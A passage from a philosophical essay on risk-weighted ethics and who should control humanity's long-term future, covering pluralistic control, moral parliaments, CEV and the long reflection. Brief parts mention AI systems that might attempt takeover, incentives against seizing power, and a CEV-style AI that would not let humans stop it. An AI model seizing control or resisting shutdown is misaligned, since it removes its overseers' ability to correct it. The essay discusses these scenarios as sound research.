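The last row is close to the most caution Buchak considers reasonable. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* Buchak's suggestion that a person may reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but not much more.

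That limit doesn't settle how to treat small chances. Squaring turns a 10% chance into 1%, so Sheila would rather see two birds for certain than have a 10% chance of seeing 100. A less risk-averse evaluator could give the worse half of the distribution three times the weight of the better half, and weight outcomes equally within each half, so that a 10% chance counts as 5%. This evaluator's certainty equivalent for the random controller is 0.086, so they would give up 48% of its expected value instead of 71%. They would need only a 33% chance of success to give up a sure 1/6.

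Even squaring probabilities gives little protection against fanaticism. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth at most about 10^−22 of the best feasible future. An evaluator who squares probabilities would still trade that utopia for any chance of the best future above 10^−11 (the square root of 10^−22), or 1 in 100 billion, with extinction otherwise. Risk weighting makes a large difference when the sure alternative is worth a decent fraction of the best future, but it can't prevent such gambles when the alternative is worth only a tiny fraction.

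### When the gamble includes terrible futures

Risk weighting matters more if the controller might create something worse than extinction. Suppose a controller has a 50% chance of a future worth 1, a 30% chance of one worth 0 and a 20% chance of one worth −1. The expected value is 0.3, but with r(p) = p² the gamble is worth

−1 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.5² × 1 = −0.11

which is below extinction.

For the risk-averse evaluator, a 13% chance of −1 is enough to cancel a 50% chance of the best feasible future. A value of −1 means a future as bad as the best feasible one is good. Someone who went by expected value would tolerate up to a 50% chance of it. In an earlier example, a process that favoured ruthless leaders put one in charge 17% of the time. If ruthless rule were as bad as −1, the risk-averse evaluator would rank such a process below extinction, even if the winner otherwise had good prospects.

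An evaluator who ranks the gamble on this controller below extinction would prefer almost any form of pluralistic control without a similar danger. The ranking doesn't mean choosing extinction, because there are usually other options.

### Pluralistic control is a gamble too

No real division of power guarantees a value of 1/6. The hundred independent regions from the five-decision example average 1/6, but their combined value varies slightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Squaring lowers their certainty equivalent to 0.152, which is still more than three times the single controller's 0.048.

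Much of this advantage disappears if the regions can fail together. Suppose there is some chance that one ideology spreads everywhere and gives all hundred regions the same quality, and that the regions are otherwise independent.

| Chance of a shared ideology | Expected value | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.152 |
| 25% | 0.167 | 0.115 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.048 |

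This danger doesn't change the expected value, but a risk-averse evaluator should care a great deal about whether the regions would really think for themselves.

Divided control may also carry risks, such as war or a wasteful race for space. Someone who goes by expected value would prefer the single controller if there were any chance of such a collapse reducing the future's value to 0, because the two averages are otherwise equal. An evaluator who squares probabilities would still prefer the regions unless the chance of collapse were above 44%. If collapse instead led to a future worth −1, a chance of about 5% would remove the regions' advantage over a controller without that risk, and a chance of about 7% would make this evaluator rank the regions below extinction.

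Adding more powerholders can't protect against ignorance about what people in general are like. In the model with bodhisattvas and rivals, a million powerholders reliably achieve about 0.5 if rivals are as rare as bodhisattvas, but 0.001 if a tenth of people are rivals. For someone who thinks the two cases equally likely, the expected value is 0.25 and the certainty equivalent, after squaring, is 0.126. A controller who yields 1 or 0 would then need a 35% chance of success to be as good as the group, compared with 50% if the group guaranteed 0.25.

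### Is risk weighting reasonable?

The best argument for risk weighting is that a moral theory can specify which futures are good without specifying how to choose under uncertainty. Pettigrew compares this to the distinction between ends and means. Two people can agree on how good and how likely every future is, yet disagree about whether to secure a decent result or aim for the best one. If Sheila may reasonably play safe with birds, someone who values every life equally may reasonably play safe with lives.

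The usual reply is that playing safe makes little sense over the long run. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, on common assumptions, rational people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then gives nearly the same advice as expected value. For example, if probabilities are squared to reflect risk aversion, a 50% chance of 1 has a certainty equivalent of 0.25. But the average of a hundred independent gambles like this has a certainty equivalent of about 0.47, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A person who faces many such choices should therefore accept nearly all the favourable ones.

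This is a good reason for risk weighting to matter little in everyday life, but humanity may choose a permanent controller only once, with no later gambles to make up for a bad outcome.

The rest of the universe could have the same effect as those later gambles if the evaluator cares about the total value of the universe, and the value elsewhere is very uncertain and doesn't depend on what happens here. An evaluator who squares probabilities ranks gambles by the worse of two tries. The worse try would almost always be the one in which the rest of the universe went worse, whatever humanity did, so humanity's result in that try would be an ordinary random one, averaging 1/6. If the value elsewhere were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 times that of our best feasible future, the random controller would add about 0.166 to the total instead of 0.048, and almost all the effect of risk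 aversion would disappear.

An evaluator could avoid this by applying risk weighting only to humanity's contribution. But MacAskill notes that risk aversion about the difference we make can conflict with stochastic dominance, just as a limit on humanity's contribution can. In the earlier example, one option added a sure 10, while the other added 111 or subtracted 89 but gave the better distribution of totals. Squaring the probability of adding 111 gives the second option's contribution a value of −39, so the evaluator would choose the sure 10.

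This seems the most serious objection to giving up a lot of upside for safety. It is weaker if humanity would tend to fail when the rest of the universe was also going badly, for example because power corrupts everywhere or because intelligent beings everywhere tend to miss the same moral truths. It also doesn't apply to someone who cares about humanity's future for its own sake and doesn't claim to be impartial.

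Thoma and Weisberg (2017) report a related problem in *Risk writ large*. Buchak's theory needs to consider a person's prospects as a whole, but one natural way of doing this for the Allais gambles makes the theory favour risk instead of avoiding it. So judging a risk function by how sensible it looks in small examples like Sheila's may be misleading.

### Whose caution should count?

Someone who chooses for others may also have a duty to consider how cautious those people are. Pettigrew describes eight roped climbers at a dangerous point on a mountain. Their leader can't consult them, but she knows that five would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit and three would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, and infers that we should give extra weight to the more cautious people when a decision could harm them.

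Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think it simpler and more natural to say that the leader has a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. That duty allows a doctor to perform a beneficial but risky operation on a patient who has consented, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient usually is. It would also count against anyone who seized control of everybody's future, and it doesn't require any particular risk function.

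Mogensen argues that deferring to other people's caution is incompatible with consequentialism. He imagines two people who both make the usual Allais choices, and a lottery whose prizes can be divided between them in two ways. Both people prefer the second way. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two people receive the same prizes between them under either division, and the only possible difference is who gets which. Choosing the second division out of respect for their preferences therefore can't make the outcome better.

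He adds that this kind of respect doesn't work for people who may never exist. To find what a gamble is worth to a person, we need to know how well off they would be in every outcome. We can't know this for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, which is the case for nearly everyone in the long-term future.

The choice may also shape the attitudes of the people who come to exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe parents who can raise a child in a quiet suburb, where the child will become cautious, or in a hectic city, where the child will become fond of risk. The child's life is equally likely to go very well or very badly in either place, though the suburb is slightly better. If the parents judge each home by the attitude it would produce, they should choose the city, because a child there would mind the gamble less. A controller who could design future minds could use the same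 reasoning to justify almost any gamble, by creating people who would have approved of it. The evaluator therefore needs to base their caution on their own reasons.

### From caution to extinction

Pettigrew argues that, for people with views common among longtermists, even moderate risk weighting may favour human extinction. He considers four futures: a billion years of great happiness, a billion years of misery, a middling future and extinction within a century. He assumes that the misery would be as bad as the happiness would be good, but 100 times less likely (1 in 10 million compared with 1 in 100,000).

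Preventing extinction makes all three of the other futures slightly more likely, including the miserable one. By expected value, it is clearly worth doing. With r(p) = p^1.5, however, the happy future gets a weight of

(10^−5)^1.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^−8

and the miserable future gets

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−7

The miserable future now counts almost five times as much as the happy one. With r(p) = p², it counts about 2,000 times as much. So a charity that works toward a peaceful end for humanity ranks above one that works to prevent extinction.

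The ranking stays the same whatever the probability of extinction, but other changes can reverse it. With an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if art, knowledge and other goods besides pleasure make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. It also soon reverses if both charities spend part of their money on improving the future in case humanity survives. Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude and says he doesn't want to change where anyone donates.

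Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that even if avoiding misery is the top priority, hastening extinction is probably a bad way to do it. However risk-averse you are, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes a happy or middling future more likely, rather than extinction. People could do this by working against permanent totalitarianism, for instance. Hastening extinction would probably also require something like war or dangerous technology, which could make a miserable future more likely, because not everyone would agree to stop having children.

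This reply is convincing, and it changes what Pettigrew's argument implies about who should control the future. The choice of who controls the future affects what happens if humanity survives. A risk-averse evaluator who fears a miserable future has a much stronger reason to choose arrangements that make one unlikely than to want no future at all.

More troublingly, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find that risk weighting can count against keeping useful options open. In their example, there is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², each planet's future is worth −2, slightly worse than extinction. Humanity can end itself now, or wait and see whether it can also prevent a civilisation from arising on another planet. There is a 50% chance that it can.

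Waiting scores worse than acting now by this evaluator's standards (−15.5 compared with −2), even though it may let them cancel a second bad gamble. Waiting cuts the chance of a utopia on the other planet from 70% to 35%, which lowers its weight from 0.49 to about 0.12. It also halves the chance of a dystopia there, but this lowers the dystopia's weight only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

The example is artificial, and they leave open whether it is a strong reason to reject Buchak's theory. But it is awkward for anyone who favours pluralistic control on the grounds that such control keeps options open. If having more options can make a situation look worse, risk weighting won't reliably support that argument.

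### Comparing moral views

The price of safety also depends on which moral view the evaluator accepts, and most people are unsure about that. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with two options:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

In an example, they consider three utilitarian views and give each a probability of one third. The first has no limit on value in either direction, the second has both an upper and a lower limit, and the third has only an upper limit. In this example, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

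If we treat the near-best future as worth 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future, each view gives the following expected values:

| Moral view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999 |

To combine the views, we need a common unit. Each view's figures set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, but nothing forces us to assume that this gap matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways to set the unit:

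- *Equal gap between extinction and the best.* We average the figures as they stand. The safety-focused option is far better, and the upside-focused option is much worse than extinction.
- *Equal variance.* We rescale each view so that a standard deviation in the value of possible futures counts the same. The two options come out close together, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead.
- *Pairwise comparison.* We look for something that two views seem to agree about, and use that to set the unit. The upside-focused option is far better.

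Pairwise comparison starts with the view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit. Both treat bad things alike, so we can assume that they agree about how bad the worst future is. The best feasible future is then 10,000 times as important on the view with no limits as on the other. The next comparison is between the two views with upper limits, which agree about good futures and so can share a unit for those.

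Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the equal-gap method depends on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the view with no limits less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary choices, which seems absurd.

Pairwise comparison has problems of its own. In a footnote, MacAskill mentions that views with no upper limit on value might instead have most of their influence in possible worlds where people could create far more value than they can here. Those views would then have very little influence on what we should do in this world.

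Risk weighting doesn't settle the disagreement between these methods. The next table applies expected value and squared probabilities to the combined figures. The two rows use different units, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Safety, expected value | Upside, expected value | Safety, r(p) = p² | Upside, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap | 0.53 | −333 | 0.48 | −633 |
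| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 | 9 | 367 |

With pairwise comparison, squaring increases the upside-focused option's lead over the "safe" option from 10 times to about 40 times. This is because the view with no limits dominates the total, and on that view a common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing. Nearly all the value of the "safe" option then comes from its 5% chance of a near-best future, which squaring reduces to 0.25%.

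A cautious person who gives much weight to linear views shouldn't assume that pluralistic control is the safe choice. If it reliably led to a pleasant civilisation around only a few stars, then on those views it would almost certainly lose nearly all the possible value. It is safe on those views only if people who want to use the distant galaxies well have a good chance of getting them.

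## Unifying some decisions and dividing the rest

A society can make a few decisions by rules that bind everyone and leave the rest to separate groups. Perhaps only a few decisions need to be the same everywhere, and people with different values might agree on those. That would weaken premise 3, the claim that only unified control can steer precisely enough to reach a near-best future.

### Which decisions need common rules

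Call a decision *common* if one group's mistake can spoil the whole future, and *separable* if the loss stays within that group's own share. Let C, a number from 0 to 1, measure how well the common decisions go. Suppose that group i holds a share sᵢ of all resources and uses it with quality rᵢ. On a linear view, the future is then worth

v = C × (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ)

A group with 1% of resources can waste at most 1% of the possible value by using its own share badly, but if it does something that halves C, it halves the value of everyone's share.

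| Decision | Who loses from a mistake | Suitable common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to carry out threats | Potentially everyone | An enforced ban |
| Who gets which parts of space | Everyone, perhaps permanently | An agreed division before anyone leaves |
| Commitments that bind everyone and can't be undone | Everyone, including people not yet born | Delay, or an expiry date |
| How a region's people live, worship and make art | Mostly that region | None |
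| Which minds a region creates and how it treats them | That region on a linear view; everyone on views where a few bad things spoil the whole | A minimum standard |

The last row shows that people need some ethical views even to decide which decisions to unify and which to divide. Someone who thinks one cruel planet ruins a galaxy-spanning civilisation will want far more common rules than a total utilitarian.

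A common rule on a separable decision is risky because, if it is wrong, it is wrong everywhere. Common rules also aren't enough on their own. If C is 0.95 and groups use their resources with an average quality of 0.95, the future is worth 0.90, which is barely near-best. Good common rules can bring C to 0.95, but on a linear view, the quality of resource use still depends on agreement or trade among people who care about distant galaxies.

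### Agreements between rivals

Most people would gain from a ban on threats, but someone has to be strong enough to enforce it, and a tyrant might seize the enforcer. Suppose that an honest enforcer prevents all threats, that a seized one brings about a future worth 0, and that everything else goes perfectly. In the earlier example, people used 1% of resources to carry out threats. If one unit of bad cancels one unit of good, the future without a ban is worth 0.98, so the enforcer is worth creating only if the chance of a seizure is below 2%. If one unit of bad cancels 50 units of good, the future without a ban is worth 0.49, and the enforcer is worth creating even if the chance of a seizure is 50%.

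Rivals might avoid this danger by enforcing an agreement on each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, it ranks this gamble equal to a guaranteed

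√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

An even split would guarantee each country 5,000. Both would prefer that split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

The result depends heavily on diminishing returns. A country with linear aims would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would very slightly prefer to gamble. The deal appeals least to anyone who wants as many galaxies as possible, though they might still accept it to avoid the losses of fighting or because they expect to trade later.

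Forethought suggests that the two countries could enforce the split by growing in step and retaliating against small violations. This would work only if each could observe the other's strength, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. They might also need to stay vulnerable on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences.

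Such a treaty doesn't require one supreme power, but it lets whoever is already strong set the rules. Everyone else gets what the two countries choose to leave them. If each country pursued a single set of values, the world would have only two powerholders, far fewer than the thousands that seemed best in the model with bodhisattvas and rivals.

Rivals may also have little time to agree on a division of space. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. A country with such a lead has less to gain from sharing space.

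To protect people who bargain this early, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms and capping the share of future resources they can stake. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad treaty, but it also reopens the contest, possibly after one side has pulled ahead.

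### Shares that make seizing power less attractive

Carlsmith's case for sharing power is based on incentives. If value is fragile, each party expects almost nothing from a future someone else controls, so each has a strong reason to take control first. A party that could count on a decent outcome without taking control would have less reason to try.

Suppose that total control is worth 1 to a party, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the peaceful alternative is worth b. If it cares only about these outcomes, the party should try to seize control only when its chance of success is greater than b. A party that expects to be shut out has a b near 0, so even a slim chance is worth taking. Guaranteeing it 1% of all resources would raise b only to 0.01 if it values resources linearly, but might raise it to 0.99 if its aims are easily satisfied.

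The guarantee also has to be credible. If the party thinks there is only a 50% chance that others will honour it, and expects to get nothing if they don't, its b falls from 0.99 to about 0.5.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems that might try to take over, but he points out that people also fear being cut out and may act on that fear. He acknowledges that if seizing power is easy enough, a party that already has 99% of what it wants may still do it for the last 1%. Moral scruples might stop it, but being given a generous share wouldn't be enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests making AI systems risk-averse, so that they would be more likely to strike a deal than attempt a takeover.

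Guaranteed shares could take up very little of the available resources. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have met their core needs and desires, and that advanced AI would make it easy to keep them satisfied. Giving a whole star system to each of the 8 billion people alive today would use less than a trillionth of the reachable star systems. Giving a galaxy to each of 1,000 moral views would use one reachable galaxy in 20 million.

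The shares still need careful rules. If every new person were entitled to a star system, people who could copy themselves would have a reason to do so as fast as possible. Fixing the total for each founding group would be safer. People might also sell their shares for very little before they understood what the shares were worth, or use them to create something terrible.

Making these small shares too large or too small would lose little value on linear views. But guaranteeing them doesn't determine who gets the rest of the universe, which holds almost all the value on those views.

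### Pooling everyone's values

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Bostrom described the *moral parliament*, an idea he was developing with Ord. It was meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. This gives delegates of the leading theory a reason to compromise even when they have a majority.

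A society could use a similar parliament to represent the moral views of its members. Suppose 70 of 100 delegates hold a common-sense view, on which the Milky Way accounts for 0.99 of the possible value and all other galaxies for 0.01. The other 30 are total utilitarians, who care almost entirely about the other galaxies.

| How the parliament decides | Value on the common-sense view | Value on the utilitarian view |
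|---|---|---|
| The majority takes everything | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A lottery weighted by seats | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A bargain that divides the galaxies | 0.99 | almost 1.00 |

Both groups prefer the bargain to a lottery. Compared with majority rule, however, the bargain would leave the common-sense delegates 0.01 worse off, and the utilitarians have nothing to offer them in return.

Delegates imagined by one person can believe in a lottery that never takes place, but real delegates would soon notice that the majority always won. A society would therefore have to hold the lottery whenever bargaining failed, which would be reckless for shared decisions. If 1% of delegates wanted something disastrous and refused to bargain, a hundred separate lotteries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster. A better default would be to divide separable resources in proportion to seats and require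 broad agreement before anyone does something irreversible that affects everyone.

The default also needs protection from threats, since a group that can make failure to agree worse for the others can demand more from them. Whoever allocates the seats also has great influence over the result. If seats depend on how many people hold each view, a correct view that nobody holds gets no seats, and no voting rule can fix that.

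Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that, instead of people bargaining, a very powerful AI system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. The system would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or were too hard to predict. It could also replace itself with a different process if people would want that. Yudkowsky hoped that drawing on everyone's wishes would give people less reason to fight over who built the system.

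This is unified control without a ruler's private values, so it is a serious candidate for satisfying premise 4, the claim that some available controller might aim at the right target. But the results depend on how far people would agree after reflection. If they would agree only that nobody should start wars or destroy the universe, the system would enforce little more than common rules and leave the rest to separate groups. If they would all agree on something mediocre, the system would build that everywhere.

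The programmers would need enormous power to launch such a system, and everyone else would have to trust them not to substitute their own wishes. They would also have to decide whose wishes count. Animals and digital minds might matter only as much as humans turned out to care about them.

A mistake in the prediction could be permanent. Yudkowsky's original proposal includes a possible safeguard, a final judge who could veto the predicted result but not edit it. The judge would have to recognise a subtle moral error in a future unlike anything people have seen. Yudkowsky has since said that a system of this type would not let humans stop it, and Carlsmith's impression is that Yudkowsky now considers such a system too difficult to aim for.

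### Waiting before anything irreversible

If people don't yet know what is valuable, they could put off major decisions until they do. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, defines the *long reflection* as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value, possibly before deciding something as momentous as whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

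Waiting that long would be dangerous. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that reduces the future's value to 0. The chance of getting through 10,000 years is then only 37%, so the reflection would have to make the future about 2.7 times as valuable to make up for that risk. Waiting ten years would carry a risk of only 0.1%.

Estimates of how long reflection would take have fallen sharply. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) reports that MacAskill spoke in 2018 of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, but that people in the field now take seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough, because AI systems could do much of the thinking. Torges objects that reflection includes both learning, which AI can greatly speed up, and changing what one values, which people do at a human pace. If he is right, a few months of reflection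 might leave powerholders very well informed but with much the same desires as before.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that a long reflection is workable. Humanity would first have to eliminate the worst risks, which is difficult, and then sustain the reflection without harming people or the environment. He also suggests that moral philosophy may need to take place within ordinary life. That would be a reason to let many societies keep living in their own ways during the reflection.

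The wait needn't put every decision on hold. *For A Deep Reflection* reports Ord as saying he never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and argues that people should at least reflect before private actors transform the universe through unplanned decisions. A ban on settling distant space wouldn't affect most decisions on Earth, but it would have to bind everyone, since a single early launch could defeat it.

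A decentralised, competitive world might also derail philosophical progress more easily, as a commenter on *How to make the future better* worries. This concern supports shared limits on competition, but not putting one person in charge of philosophical reflection.

Whoever enforces the ban could also refuse to end it. The rules could set an end date and require broad agreement for any extension, so that the enforcers couldn't prolong their power alone. But an end date would encourage people to prepare for a race, so they would need to agree before the wait began on how to divide space.

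### Steering without a fixed destination

MacAskill's idea of viatopia is broader than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage in which society is already heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. The essay contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a chosen ideal society, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopians have usually been wrong about what was ideal. Protopians have no good way to prioritize when many problems arrive at once, and may accept short-term gains that cause long-term harm.

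The philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought applies the idea to whole societies. Whatever future its members are aiming for, a society benefits from abundance, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk, gains from trade and the ability to avoid war. The essay adds conditions that would help a society choose well:

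- Many different futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments tend to win over time.
- Decision-making helps people achieve what they value.
- The structures that protect all this are hard to overturn.

Viatopia is desirable almost by definition, so the open question is whether these conditions would put a society on track. Abundance and safety could just as easily preserve a common-sense utopia whose contented members never ask what they are missing. Getting on track therefore depends mostly on the conditions about reflection and argument, which are the hardest to turn into institutions.

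The conditions can also conflict. A structure that is hard to overturn makes its own mistakes hard to correct, and it rules out futures that would require changing it. The best compromise may be to make permanent the means of correction, such as free speech, the right to leave and a workable way to amend the rules, while leaving substantive policies open. Forethought presents the list as provisional and doesn't say who should put it into practice.

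A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's essays questioned whether society should have a destination even in this loose sense. The essays compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The reader prefers to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and thinks the crew should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions. The reader agrees that near-best futures are rare but expects society to miss them whichever approach it takes.

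Moorhouse accepted much of this. He agreed that the strategy with the best chance of a great future may have a lower expected value than others. His example was centralising power on a massive scale and hoping that whoever holds it uses it well. He hopes that aiming for great futures and making gradual improvements involve similar actions in practice, and he thinks concentrated power looks bad under both approaches.

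The two approaches can still lead to different choices. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Suppose a society can secure a future worth 0.15, or try for the best feasible future, worth 1, and end up with 0.02 if it fails. By expected value, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 13%.

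A divided society doesn't have to make this choice all at once, because different regions can try different directions. In the example with five large decisions, a hundred independent regions produced an average value of 1/6, as did one random controller. But if every region could recognise the best of the hundred and copied it, the average would be

100/105 ≈ 0.95

If each region could compare itself with only two others and copied the best of the three, the average would still be 3/8. This challenges premise 3, because a society could hit a narrow target through trial and imitation without anyone controlling the whole.

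The regions would have to judge value accurately. If they copied whichever neighbour was richest or most entertaining, they could all make the same mistake. People might also fail to recognise a near-best society if it seemed alien or repellent. And the regions would need to stay in contact and willing to change, so most of this search would have to happen before settlers spread too far apart to learn from one another.
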